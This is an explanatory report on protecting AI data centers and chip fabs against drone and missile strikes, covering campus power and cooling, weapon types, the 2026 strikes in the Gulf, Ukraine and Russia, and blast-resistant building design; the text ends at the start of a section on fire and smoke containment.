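# Protecting AI data centers and chip fabs against military strikes: hardening, burial, air defense, dispersion and backup power

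## What a strike on an AI facility damages and how it can be protected

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train artificial intelligence models or run them for users. Semiconductor factories, called fabs, make the chips inside. Data centers and fabs are large, expensive and fixed in place. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

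States and companies can protect AI facilities against military strikes by strengthening buildings, putting them underground, defending the air above them, spreading computing over several sites and securing the power supply. How much these measures help depends on the weapon, the part of the site it hits and what the owner most needs to save. Data centers best illustrate the general problem, while fabs also have machines that need ultra-clean air and vibration-free floors.

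### The parts of a campus

The largest AI data centers are campuses of several buildings that share power, cooling and network connections. Engineers measure their size by IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment alone draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A 1 GW site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, and a whole site typically draws 1.3 times its IT load, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.

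A hypothetical campus with an IT load of 500 MW draws about 650 MW in total and has ten buildings. Each building has five data halls, the rooms that hold the servers in racks a little over two meters tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Most of the campus's cost is in these rooms. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, the campus costs $19 billion, and each of its fifty data halls holds about $260 million of computing equipment.

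*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes how electricity gets from the grid to the servers. High-voltage lines end at a substation on the site, where large transformers lower the voltage from above 100 kilovolts to between 11 and 33. Switchgear (cabinets of breakers and switches) distributes the power among the buildings, and smaller transformers next to each data hall lower the voltage again to 415 volts. If the grid fails, batteries can run the servers for five to ten minutes, and diesel generators need about one minute to reach full output. Operators commonly store enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours. The hypothetical campus would need eight transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 MW each) plus a spare, and more than 200 generators of 3 MW if backup power is to cover the full load. Epoch AI finds that generator capacity at the largest AI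 sites is increasingly well below peak demand.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the building. Chillers with large fans or towers where water evaporates then release the heat, a step called heat rejection. This equipment needs open air, so it stands around the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can see it. A few cloud data centers have no such equipment visible from above, but Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as racks draw more power. Cooling also matters more than its share of the cost suggests. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues judge that cooling failures typically disrupt a data center more than electrical faults do.

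The fiber-optic cables that connect the campus to outside networks run mostly underground and enter the buildings at a few points. A break can cut off a site that has only one cable route, but crews can usually splice a cable within days.

The servers, batteries and indoor switchgear have a roof and walls around them, while the substation, generators and cooling plant generally have only a fence. The large transformers are the hardest outdoor parts to replace, because manufacturers build each one to suit a particular transmission line. *Mind the gap*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives an average wait of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, against 44 weeks for switchgear. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity units, and National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* adds that delivery times vary with maker,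 size and voltage. An owner without a spare can expect to wait two to four years, though a government can shorten the wait by giving a damaged site priority over other buyers.

### Chips, use and data

A strike can have three different results, and a measure that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

Chips are the most expensive loss per square meter, and fire, blast, fragments or water can destroy them. The owner's ability to replace them depends on its money, manufacturers' order backlogs and export controls. Yandex ran three supercomputers on American-designed Nvidia chips in the buildings that Ukraine struck, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing them. The Council bases this on where the machines were located and does not establish how many burned.

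Loss of use means that a facility cannot operate although its most valuable equipment survives. On the invented campus, a warhead that wrecks one data hall destroys 2 percent of the chips, while damage that stops the shared power or cooling can idle all of them without damaging any. The outage lasts until the slowest repair is finished. If the owner writes off $13 billion of computing equipment over five years, each idle day wastes about $7 million of its value.

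Whether a strike destroys data permanently depends almost entirely on whether the owner kept a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so keeping a copy in another region costs almost nothing compared with the campus. After the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon could not restore data that existed only at two of the damaged facilities, though it said most customers had recovered from backups or from data that remained accessible.

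One hit can produce all three results. The Gulf strikes damaged structures, interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Fire alone can also disable a data center. In 2021, a fire at a data center of the French company OVHcloud took about 3.6 million websites offline (Rough, 2025, *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*). Much of the damage from a small warhead may come from the fire it starts.

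### The weapons

A one-way attack drone is a pilotless aircraft that carries explosives and blows up on impact. It usually flies to coordinates programmed before launch. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, an entry in a Washington think tank's missile catalog, lists a speed of 180 km/h, a payload of 20 to 50 kg and a range of 1,000 to 2,500 km. If sensors detect such a drone 100 km away, the defender has about 33 minutes before it arrives.

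The main difficulty with propeller drones is therefore their number, not the time available to stop them. A Ukrainian air-defense colonel said in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times* that Ukraine stops between 80 and 93 percent of them, which would mean that 7 to 20 out of 100 get through. The claim comes from a party to the war and describes a national network with years of practice. A company that puts a few guns around one campus should expect to stop a smaller share.

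Russia responded to its losses with jet engines and heavier warheads:

- The Geran-3 reaches 550 km/h according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, and about 595 km/h according to CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West*. CEPA also describes a 90 kg warhead, in use on the Geran family since 2024, that can pierce fortified structures.
- The Geran-5, which Russia first used in early 2026, carries 90 kg at up to 600 km/h over nearly 1,000 km, as Ukrainian military intelligence told Kyiv Post's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Geran-5 Drone Can Fly 600 km/h, Carry 90 kg Warhead*.

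At these speeds, the 33 minutes drop to about ten. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said in 2025 that the Geran-3 looks like a cruise missile on radar and that some Ukrainian systems cannot intercept it, according to The Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year*. But the colonel quoted by Euromaidan Press considers the jet version easier to detect on radar and vulnerable to shoulder-fired missiles.

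Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere under engine power for their whole route, often close to the ground. The American Tomahawk carries about 450 kg, nine times the payload of a Shahed, at roughly 880 km/h. Because the curve of the earth hides low aircraft, a radar on a 20-meter mast first detects a missile flying at 50 meters when it is about 48 km away. That leaves the defender a little over three minutes. Protecting a site against cruise missiles therefore requires sensors on aircraft or high ground, and walls that can withstand a much larger charge than a Shahed's.

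A ballistic missile burns its engine for the first part of the flight and then follows an arc. The warning time depends on how long the flight lasts. For a launch at 45 degrees over flat ground, without air resistance, the flight time is t = √(2R/g), where R is the distance and g is the acceleration of gravity. A missile with a range of 1,000 km would fly for about seven and a half minutes and need a launch speed of √(gR), or about 11,000 km/h. Short-range types commonly carry around 500 kg. The missile falls steeply onto its target, so the roof matters more than the walls, and the defender needs specialized interceptors. Hypersonic weapons travel above five times the speed of sound, as many ballistic missiles do, but they also maneuver along the way. Some glide at lower altitudes, where ground radars detect them later and their point of impact is harder to predict.

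Penetrating weapons pass through earth, rock or concrete before they explode. They range from bombs of about 900 kg to the American GBU-57, which weighs some 13,600 kg and needs a heavy bomber to carry it. The warning time for a bomb that size runs from when the bomber is detected to when it releases the bomb, and may be zero if the bomber is stealthy. Few attackers own such weapons, and a facility owner who fears only drones need not pay for protection against penetrating weapons.

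### Why fences and guards do not stop an air attack

Commercial data centers have guards, cameras, fences and locked doors, which work against intruders. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) defines a physical attack in terms of an individual or group with physical access to the site, but a drone can attack without that access. At a conference covered in IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026), Jaz Banga, who runs a company that sells airspace security, said that good cameras, facial recognition and metal detectors don't stop an armed drone. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Gulf strikes support his claim.

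The law also limits American operators, who may detect drones over their land but must wait for new rules before they can bring one down, according to *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, from the trade site Autonomy Global. They need no such approval to strengthen their facilities physically. Private guards and whichever local officers the dispatcher can send respond to incidents, a former police official writes in Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*.

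Data center engineers plan for machines that break down one at a time. Suppose each of the nine transformers on the invented campus is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are out at once, which is more than the one spare can cover, is 1 − 0.99⁹ − 9 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸, or about 0.3 percent. This figure doesn't apply to an attack, because the spare stands in the same yard as the other transformers and a single explosion or oil fire can disable several at once. Backup equipment protects against attack only if distance or a solid barrier separates it from the equipment it backs up.

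### Five measures

Hardening means building or altering a structure so it withstands blast, fragments and fire. Burial puts the data halls under soil or rock, which a weapon must get through before it can harm the servers. Air defense detects incoming weapons and shoots them down, jams them or diverts them. Dispersion divides computing among sites far enough apart that one attack cannot disable them all. Backup power keeps a site running on its own generators, batteries and fuel when an attack cuts the main supply.

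The table gives a rough rating of each measure for a well-built example.

| Measure | One-way attack drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | Penetrating weapons | Outcome it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Good for buildings, poor for outdoor cooling | Near misses, some direct hits | Near misses | Little | Destruction of chips |
| Burial | Very good for data halls | Very good for data halls | Good if deep enough | Depends on depth and rock | Destruction of chips |
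| Air defense | Good until numbers overwhelm it | Fair, if sensors see low enough | Only with specialized interceptors | Only if it stops the carrier aircraft or missile | All three |
| Dispersion | Same against every weapon | Same | Same | Same | Loss of data, part of loss of use |
| Backup power | Helps if generators survive | Same | Same | Same | Loss of use |

Dispersion and backup power have the same entry in every weapon column because they reduce the owner's losses after a hit rather than stop the weapon. The size of the warhead matters only because it affects how much of the site survives. Dispersion does not protect the chips at the site under attack, and a second site can take over only as much work as its spare capacity allows.

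Burying a data center under ten meters of rock may keep every server intact, but heat still has to reach open air and electricity still has to come in. An attacker who cannot reach the data halls may therefore still put the site out of use with a 50 kg warhead, unless the owner also protects or duplicates the equipment on the surface. Two days of diesel for backup generators will cover an ordinary grid failure, but not the loss of a transformer, which can take more than two years to replace. Generators also cannot keep a campus running if it has lost its cooling.

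## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

Drones put data centers out of service in four countries during 2026. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, Russia began striking data centers in Ukraine in September, and Ukraine hit at least five in Russia in October. Most reports of the damage come from the owners and the warring governments, who all have reasons to distort it.

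The table lists the best-documented cases. The Gulf entries come from Amazon notices quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed the president of MiroHost, which owned the Kyiv site, for Scientific American. The dates for Russia come from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

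| Site | Date of strike | What stopped | Last reported state | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE | 1 March | Two of three zones | Data held only in one zone is lost; repairs continue | Help Net Security |
| Amazon, Bahrain | 1–2 March | One zone, then the whole region in April | Data held only in Bahrain is lost | Help Net Security |
| MiroHost, Kyiv | 23 September | Whole site | Site destroyed; most clients run from reserves abroad | Stokel-Walker |
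| Yandex, Sasovo | 8 October | Whole site | No restart date | ABC News |
| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | Part of the site | No restart date | ABC News |
| Yandex, Vladimir | 11 October | Whole site | No restart date | ABC News |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | Unclear | Unclear | ABC News |
| Site serving VKontakte, St. Petersburg | 18 October | Unclear | Unclear | ABC News |

### Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain

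Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, each a cluster of one or more data centers. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 km of one another, and fast links connect them (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If an ordinary fire or power cut stops one zone, the others can take over, but a drone with a range of 1,000 km or more can reach any of them.

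At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects hit a data center in Amazon's UAE zone mec1-az2. An early notice from Amazon, which appears in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, described sparks and a fire. Firefighters shut off the power to the building, including its generators, so backup power was no help during the fire even if every generator still worked. Amazon had to wait for permission to switch the power back on. Both ballistic missiles and drones were hitting targets around Dubai at the time, but Amazon later blamed drones for the damage.

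Amazon's notices from the next two days, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), show how the failure spread. Amazon's file-storage service, S3, ran normally after the first zone went down. Some 18 hours after the first strike, Amazon confirmed that a second zone had lost power. S3 then began to fail, because Amazon had designed it to survive the loss of only one zone. Customers could not start new virtual machines even in the third zone, which was still running. By Amazon's account, S3 kept working for most of a day after the first strike, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous.

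The structural damage, power loss and water damage that Amazon reported on 2 March form a chain, in which each step can reach equipment that the one before it spared:

- The explosion breaks part of the building and starts a fire.
- Firefighters cut the power so they can work safely, which stops the servers and the cooling throughout the building.
- Water runs into rooms that neither the blast nor the flames touched.
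- Wet electronics can short-circuit when the power returns, so crews have to dry and inspect them before a restart.

Amazon did not break down its losses by cause, so the share of hardware ruined by water is unknown. Measures against smoke and water damage are part of the building's design.

Amazon's early repair estimates were far too optimistic. On 2 March it expected repairs to take at least a day, but later that day it warned of a prolonged recovery. Its engineers changed the software so that S3 could store and return new files using the remaining equipment, and this was working by 3 March. Many older files remained unavailable until crews could repair the buildings. Amazon then stopped posting general updates and wrote to affected customers directly, which is one reason the public record of the repair is thin.

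On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon announced that some of the data was lost. The Associated Press counts two sites where the company could not restore access, but the notices cover more than two buildings. In the UAE, customers lost everything they had stored only in the mec1-az2 zone, according to the copy of the notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. Amazon was still trying to recover resources in the other two zones. One of those zones had been running normally on 2 March, and Amazon did not explain in the notice what happened to it afterwards.

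Customers of Amazon's Bahrain region lost everything they had stored only there. A drone that landed near the facility damaged its infrastructure, though none hit it directly. Customers began to see errors at about 9 a.m. local time on 2 March, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). The region kept running on its other zones until April, when trouble in a second zone took it offline. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

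After the first strike, Amazon had told its Bahrain customers to leave, and most did so in the month or so before the second zone failed. Customers who stayed and had no copy elsewhere lost their data. A first strike can therefore serve as a warning to cloud customers, provided the site survives long enough for them to copy their data out.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centers on 23 September. By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies and hit some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports at least six damaged data centers and says a strike on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet for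 about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The Russian Defense Ministry says the data centers processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces.

Stokel-Walker gives the best account of a single site, the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian company that hosts websites and registers domain names. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that he drove there after a call on 23 September and saw a column of black smoke. The attack destroyed the site, but the employees survived because they were in a shelter elsewhere. Stokel-Walker does not name the weapon, but Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* reports that the trade publication DCD attributes the damage to drones.

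About one MiroHost client in twenty was affected. The company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian infrastructure. Olshansky doubts that physical protection could have saved the building. He said that no fire suppression system is designed for a direct hit, and he considers a deep underground site unrealistic. He is describing his own company's decision. The interview does not establish how long the affected clients were offline or whether they lost data.

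The strikes on Ukraine continued after October:

- On 22 November AiF's *ВС РФ поразили серверные помещения ЦОД и объекты НПЗ на Украине* (2026) reported that Geran drones had hit the server rooms of a company called MKM Telecom.
- Overnight into 2 December, drones hit a regional data center in Dnipro, according to TASS's *Russian strikes hit Ukrainian data center, logistics hubs, locomotive*.
- On 3 December Zvezda's *Российские дроны поразили центр обработки данных в Киевской области* (2026) reported a strike on a data center in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv.

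All three claims come from the Russian Defense Ministry, and the reports are by Russian outlets. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) noted that the extent of the damage in Dnipro was unknown. The reports give engineers little information about how a data center fails. In its November and December statements, the ministry also listed high-voltage substations among the targets, so a Ukrainian data center may need its generators even if no drone hits the building.

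### Five sites in Russia

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers between 8 and 11 October (some reports count only the five largest). The three have a combined capacity of about 115 MW, according to Antoniuk.

The first strike started a fire at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and Yandex halted the whole site. The data center occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant that supplies defense companies, and Meduza reported that day that the intended target was unclear. Two more strikes on Yandex sites within three days make it unlikely that the data center was hit by accident. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also acknowledged attacks on Russian data centers that week and described them as a response to Russia's own attacks.

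Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives Kaluga's capacity as 63 MW, which leaves about 52 MW for the other two sites. The drones disabled part of the infrastructure at Kaluga, the only one of the three that did not shut down completely. The data center consists of separate modules, and Yandex said that several of them were out of action. It is uncertain whether the gaps between modules saved the rest or the drones hit only a few.

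The Vladimir site went completely offline on 11 October. Benson (2026) writes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that serious damage was reported at all three locations. Yandex said it could hardly give a timeline for restoring the equipment.

The outages spread well beyond Yandex's own services. Its cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the company has not said how many the strikes affected. People could not order taxis or make payments, and some Russian courts reportedly postponed sessions because they lost access to their databases. Two weeks after the first strike, the Associated Press described the disruptions as lasting. Most experts it consulted expected repairs to take months, if not years.

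On 14 October drones struck the data center at Balakovo, on the Volga, of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, called it the country's biggest data center, although Tom's Hardware had said the same of one in Kaluga five days earlier. The bank had no large outages immediately afterwards, according to CNews' *Власти выдали ЦОДам требования по защите от атак БПЛА* (2026), but LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) reports trouble with Sberbank's services and with GigaChat, its AI model. User complaints do not show what the Balakovo strike did, because Yandex's cloud, which many Russian businesses depended on, was failing in the same weeks.

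Four days later Ukraine hit a data center in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook. Even less is known about this site. LB.ua writes that Yandex and Sberbank acknowledged hits on their facilities, but it mentions only service failures for VK, the company that runs VKontakte. It also counts hits on six of the three companies' twelve large data centers, while the Associated Press and Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) count five. LB.ua names only five regions, so its sixth site may be a second building in one of them or a mistake.

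### The dispute over Yandex's supercomputers

Two of the three Yandex sites held the company's supercomputers, which it used to train its language models. Yandex wrote in 2021 that two of the machines, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. All three run on Nvidia A100 processors. Both sites shut down completely, so all three machines must have stopped at least for a time, but it is disputed whether they survived.

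T-invariant, an independent Russian science publication, first reported that the strikes might have disabled all three, given their locations. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarizes T-invariant's later account of how the damage occurred. Yandex cools its data centers with outside air, so when the buildings burned, the cooling system drew in soot and other combustion products, which settled in the server racks and caused short circuits. By this account, cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing the damaged processors under sanctions would take years.

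Yandex at first declined to say whether the strikes had affected its supercomputers. In late October it announced that they were undamaged and that crews were installing them at new locations. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) notes that the company gave no restart date. A second report, *«Яндекс» спас свои суперкомпьютеры* (2026), repeats the announcement, so it is not independent confirmation.

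Independent evidence only partly supports the soot account. Four months before the strikes, CNews' *«Яндекс» модернизировал дата-центры для быстрого внедрения ИИ* (2026) reported that Yandex's data centers used outside air for cooling, without additional chilling. Yandex had no reason then to invent this detail, and it makes T-invariant's mechanism plausible. But the report describes Yandex's data centers in general and does not establish that smoke reached the supercomputer rooms or that the fans kept running during the fire.

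Images of smoke over Sasovo also do not show whether the machines survived. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* concluded from the size of the fire that they probably had not. But Chervonenkis consists of only 199 of the tens of thousands of servers at the site, so a fire could close the building without reaching them. Soot can travel much farther than flames, which is why the cooling system is so important to T-invariant's argument.

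Both sides could also be partly right. Servers lightly coated in soot may fail at first but work again after cleaning, and a company might then call them undamaged. An inspection by outsiders or a new benchmark run would be much better evidence than either side has offered. The machines' latest places in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, date from June, so they don't show the machines' condition after the strikes. If all three are running again within a few months, T-invariant's claim that replacement will take years will look wrong.

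Until then, the safest conclusion is that Yandex lost the use of the machines. The two in Sasovo had been idle for about 18 days when the company announced the move. It is harder to judge how far this sets back Russian AI. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race, but he spoke before Yandex announced that the machines had survived. In November The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) described the attacks as an added burden on an industry that already lacked chips and electricity.

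### Why MiroHost lost less service than Yandex

MiroHost and Yandex had both prepared for the loss of a data center. When MiroHost lost its Kyiv data center, about 95 percent of its clients were unaffected. Yandex lost two sites and part of a third, and its services failed across Russia and in neighboring countries.

Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six data centers in four days. Yandex had run drills for an accident that disables one. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reports that a person familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian news outlet The Bell that losing one data center need not be critical, losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could endanger the core services.

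If a company runs six equal sites at five-sixths of their capacity, any five can carry the whole load, but three can carry only 60 percent of it. An accident seldom stops three distant sites in one week, so a company that plans for accidents has little reason to pay for more spare capacity. An enemy who can reach one site can usually reach several, and can keep attacking until the spare capacity runs out. Amazon's design failed this way in both the UAE and Bahrain.

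MiroHost's reserve was larger and safer. Olshansky says the company roughly doubled its available computing capacity to prepare for an attack. The extra capacity was in countries that Russia was not bombing, so further strikes on Ukraine could not destroy it. Yandex was less free to keep reserves abroad because Russian policy requires companies to store data in Russia.

Yandex's customers had few safe places to go. After the third strike, Yandex advised them not to rely solely on switching between parts of its cloud to recover from an outage. By then it had arranged for three competitors, including VK Cloud, to take customers who wanted to move. On 18 October Ukraine struck the site serving VKontakte, which belongs to the same group as VK Cloud. It is unclear from the reports whether any of Yandex's former customers had systems in that building.

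MiroHost is only partly comparable to Yandex. It mainly hosts websites, which are small and easy to copy, while Yandex runs large, interdependent services and also trains AI models. Doubling a hosting company's capacity costs far less than building a second set of AI supercomputers. MiroHost also lost only one data center in the attack that Olshansky describes, and might have fared worse if all its capacity had been in Ukraine. Its experience is good evidence for keeping reserve capacity beyond the enemy's reach, but doesn't show how much an AI company needs.

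### What the strikes leave untested

None of the struck sites is known to be close to a gigawatt in capacity. Kaluga, at 63 MW, has about one-sixteenth of that. The largest AI campuses also depend more on liquid cooling and on a few very large transformers. Amazon reported interrupted power without naming the equipment that failed, so the Gulf strikes do not show how long a large campus would stay closed after losing its main substation.

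No struck site in these reports was underground, and no attacker is known to have used a penetrating weapon. The only weapons identified at individual data centers were drones. A heavy missile could collapse a building that a drone would only set on fire. Engineers have to estimate the effects of heavy missiles and penetrating weapons, and how well underground sites would withstand them, from tests and the history of military structures.

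The odds of a successful attack are also hard to estimate from the record, because news reports cover the drones that got through and rarely mention those that air defenses shot down on the way to a data center. ABC News noted that it was not immediately clear why air defenses near the Yandex sites had failed. Nobody can calculate what share of the drones the defenders stopped without knowing how many Ukraine launched at each site.

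## Strengthening buildings above ground

Most data centers have light roofs and thin walls, because their designers plan for wind, snow and burglars. If a warhead explodes on or beside such a building, the blast, a wave of compressed air, can break the walls and throw the pieces inward. Fragments of the warhead's casing can cut through racks, pipes and cables. Cable insulation, batteries and generator fuel can burn, and the smoke can spread to halls the fire doesn't reach. A stronger wall stops blast and fragments but doesn't keep soot out of the ventilation, so an owner has to combine several measures.

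### How distance weakens a blast

Engineers who design protective buildings start from the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the explosion in meters, and W is the weight of the explosive in kilograms of TNT. Explosions with the same Z produce the same peak pressure. Testing supports this rule, according to *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, an American military handbook. The cube root of 50 kg, the upper end of a Shahed's payload, is about 3.7, so Z at 10 m is 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7.

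*MIL-HDBK-1013/14* gives pressures, converted here to metric units, of about 200 kilopascals (kPa) at a Z of 2.4 and about 83 kPa at a Z of 3.6. A pressure of 200 kPa completely destroys an unstrengthened conventional building. Interpolating between the two values gives roughly 150 kPa for 50 kg of explosive at 10 m.

That is the pressure in the passing wave. A wall that faces the explosion stops the moving air and takes a heavier load. For a wave that strikes head-on, the pressure on the wall is

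p_r = 2p(7p₀ + 4p) / (7p₀ + p)

where p is the pressure in the passing wave and p₀ is normal air pressure, about 101 kPa. At 150 kPa, the wall takes about 460 kPa, as if 47 tonnes rested on every square meter, though only for milliseconds.

A charge eight times as large produces the same peak pressure at twice the distance, because the cube root of eight is two. For example, 400 kg at 20 m has the same scaled distance, Z, as 50 kg at 10 m. But the larger blast lasts about twice as long. A heavy concrete wall responds to the duration of the push as well as its peak, so a designer who looked only at peak pressure would underestimate the larger charge's effect on the wall.

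The next table applies the rule to payloads of different sizes and counts each payload entirely as TNT.

| Payload | Distance at 200 kPa | Distance at 83 kPa | Distance at 12 kPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (light Shahed payload) | 6.5 m | 10 m | 32 m |
| 50 kg (heavy Shahed payload) | 9 m | 13 m | 44 m |
| 90 kg (newer Geran payload) | 11 m | 16 m | 53 m |
| 450 kg (Tomahawk) | 18 m | 27 m | 91 m |

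At 12 kPa, windows break and an ordinary house suffers serious damage, but a solid concrete building should stand. The distances are approximate, since part of each payload is steel and some military explosives are stronger than TNT. They grow slowly with the size of the charge, so a Tomahawk's warhead, though much larger than a Shahed's, destroys an unstrengthened building at only about twice the distance. A near miss by either weapon may leave a well-built hall standing.

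The effects of a direct hit are much harder to calculate. Standard blast curves are accurate at medium and long scaled distances, but researchers seriously doubt them for explosions close to the structure, according to *Analysis of blast parameters in the near-field for spherical free-air explosions*, a report from the European Commission's research center. The report uses computer simulation because few experiments cover that range. *Calculation of Blast Loads for Application to Structural Components* (Karlos and Solomos, 2013) gives a procedure for preliminary design against explosions outside a building, but an owner who expects a drone to hit the roof needs more than a preliminary design.

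### Walls, roofs and spacing

A designer can keep the explosion farther away, make the main structural parts stronger and more ductile, or add sacrificial parts that break in place of the building (*Protection against attacks with the use of explosives*). A ductile wall bends a long way before it collapses. Reinforced concrete is ductile if it has enough steel in the right places, and its mass also slows its movement during a short blast.

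Concrete also stops most fragments, which distance alone does not. Suppose a warhead scatters 2,000 fragments evenly in all directions. About 1.6 would strike each square meter at 10 m, and about 0.4 at 20 m. Doubling the distance removes three-quarters of the hits, but the heavier pieces keep enough speed to pierce a steel cabinet. Outdoor equipment therefore needs a solid barrier on every side exposed to fragments. Indoors, a steel sheet or a second wall can catch the concrete that a blast knocks off the inner face of the outer wall.

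Openings need protection as well as walls, because an ordinary loading door or a straight ventilation duct lets blast and fragments into an otherwise strong hall. In July 2026 the Russian insurer VSK, which wanted to rent space for its own servers, asked data center operators for ventilation and exhaust shafts with bends in thick concrete, so that neither a drone nor its fragments could fly straight in. VSK's technical specification, which CNews obtained, calls for a building that can survive a direct hit by a drone weighing up to 350 kg, flying at 350 km/h and carrying the equivalent of 80 kg of TNT. The drone must not pierce the structure, bring down its load-bearing parts or break the seal of the data halls, battery rooms or generator rooms.

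The specification is a customer's request, and CNews names no operator that has met it, but it gives builders a basis for their calculations. An operator that promises only "protection against drones" commits itself to very little, because a drone may carry a 2 kg grenade or an 80 kg warhead, which puts a far greater load on a building. Russia has also had a building code for structures that protect against drones, SP 542, since December 2024.

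Spacing between buildings limits how much one warhead can destroy. With 50 meters between buildings, the blast from a 50 kg charge at one reaches the next at about 10 kPa, and fire doesn't easily cross the gap. Spacing doesn't help against an attacker who sends one drone for each building. It also requires more land and longer cables and pipes, which the owner has to plan before construction.

### Why nets stop light drones but not missiles

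A net or screen is meant to take damage in place of the equipment it protects. VSK asked for steel-cable mesh on a rigid frame above the generators and chillers. Its engineers expected the mesh to stretch, catch the drone and set off the warhead at a safe distance from the equipment.

Catching a drone with mesh is easier than protecting equipment from its explosion. A 350 kg drone flying at 350 km/h has a kinetic energy of about 1.7 megajoules, while 80 kg of TNT releases about 335 megajoules. Even if the mesh absorbs all of the kinetic energy, the explosion still releases more than 99 percent of the total, and only distance weakens the blast before it reaches the equipment.

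For a small quadcopter with a 2 kg charge, blast pressure falls to 83 kPa within 4.5 m, so a net that far above the equipment gives useful protection. For an 80 kg charge, the pressure takes about 15 m to fall to the same level, and building a frame to hold heavy mesh 15 m above a field of chillers would be a large construction project. A lower net may still save equipment from a direct hit, but VSK's "safe distance" is doubtful for the charge it specified. Fragments also pass through mesh, which is another reason to put solid walls between the machines.

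Nets do little against a cruise missile. A Tomahawk's warhead at cruising speed has about eight times the kinetic energy of VSK's whole drone, so it would probably tear through the mesh. If the mesh did set off the warhead, 450 kg of explosive would detonate a few meters above the equipment. Some missiles also have fuses that delay the explosion until the warhead is inside the building.

American advice on nets concerns drones much smaller than the Shahed. *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from JIATF 401, a United States task force for countering small drones, recommends concrete enclosures, hardened roofs, overhead nets and tensioned cables for power equipment. According to the guide, even modest obstacles can deter cheap consumer drones. The guide also recommends patrols to look for the drone's pilot near the site, which makes sense for a quadcopter but not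 for a Shahed launched from 1,000 km away.

### Keeping fire, water and smoke in one hall

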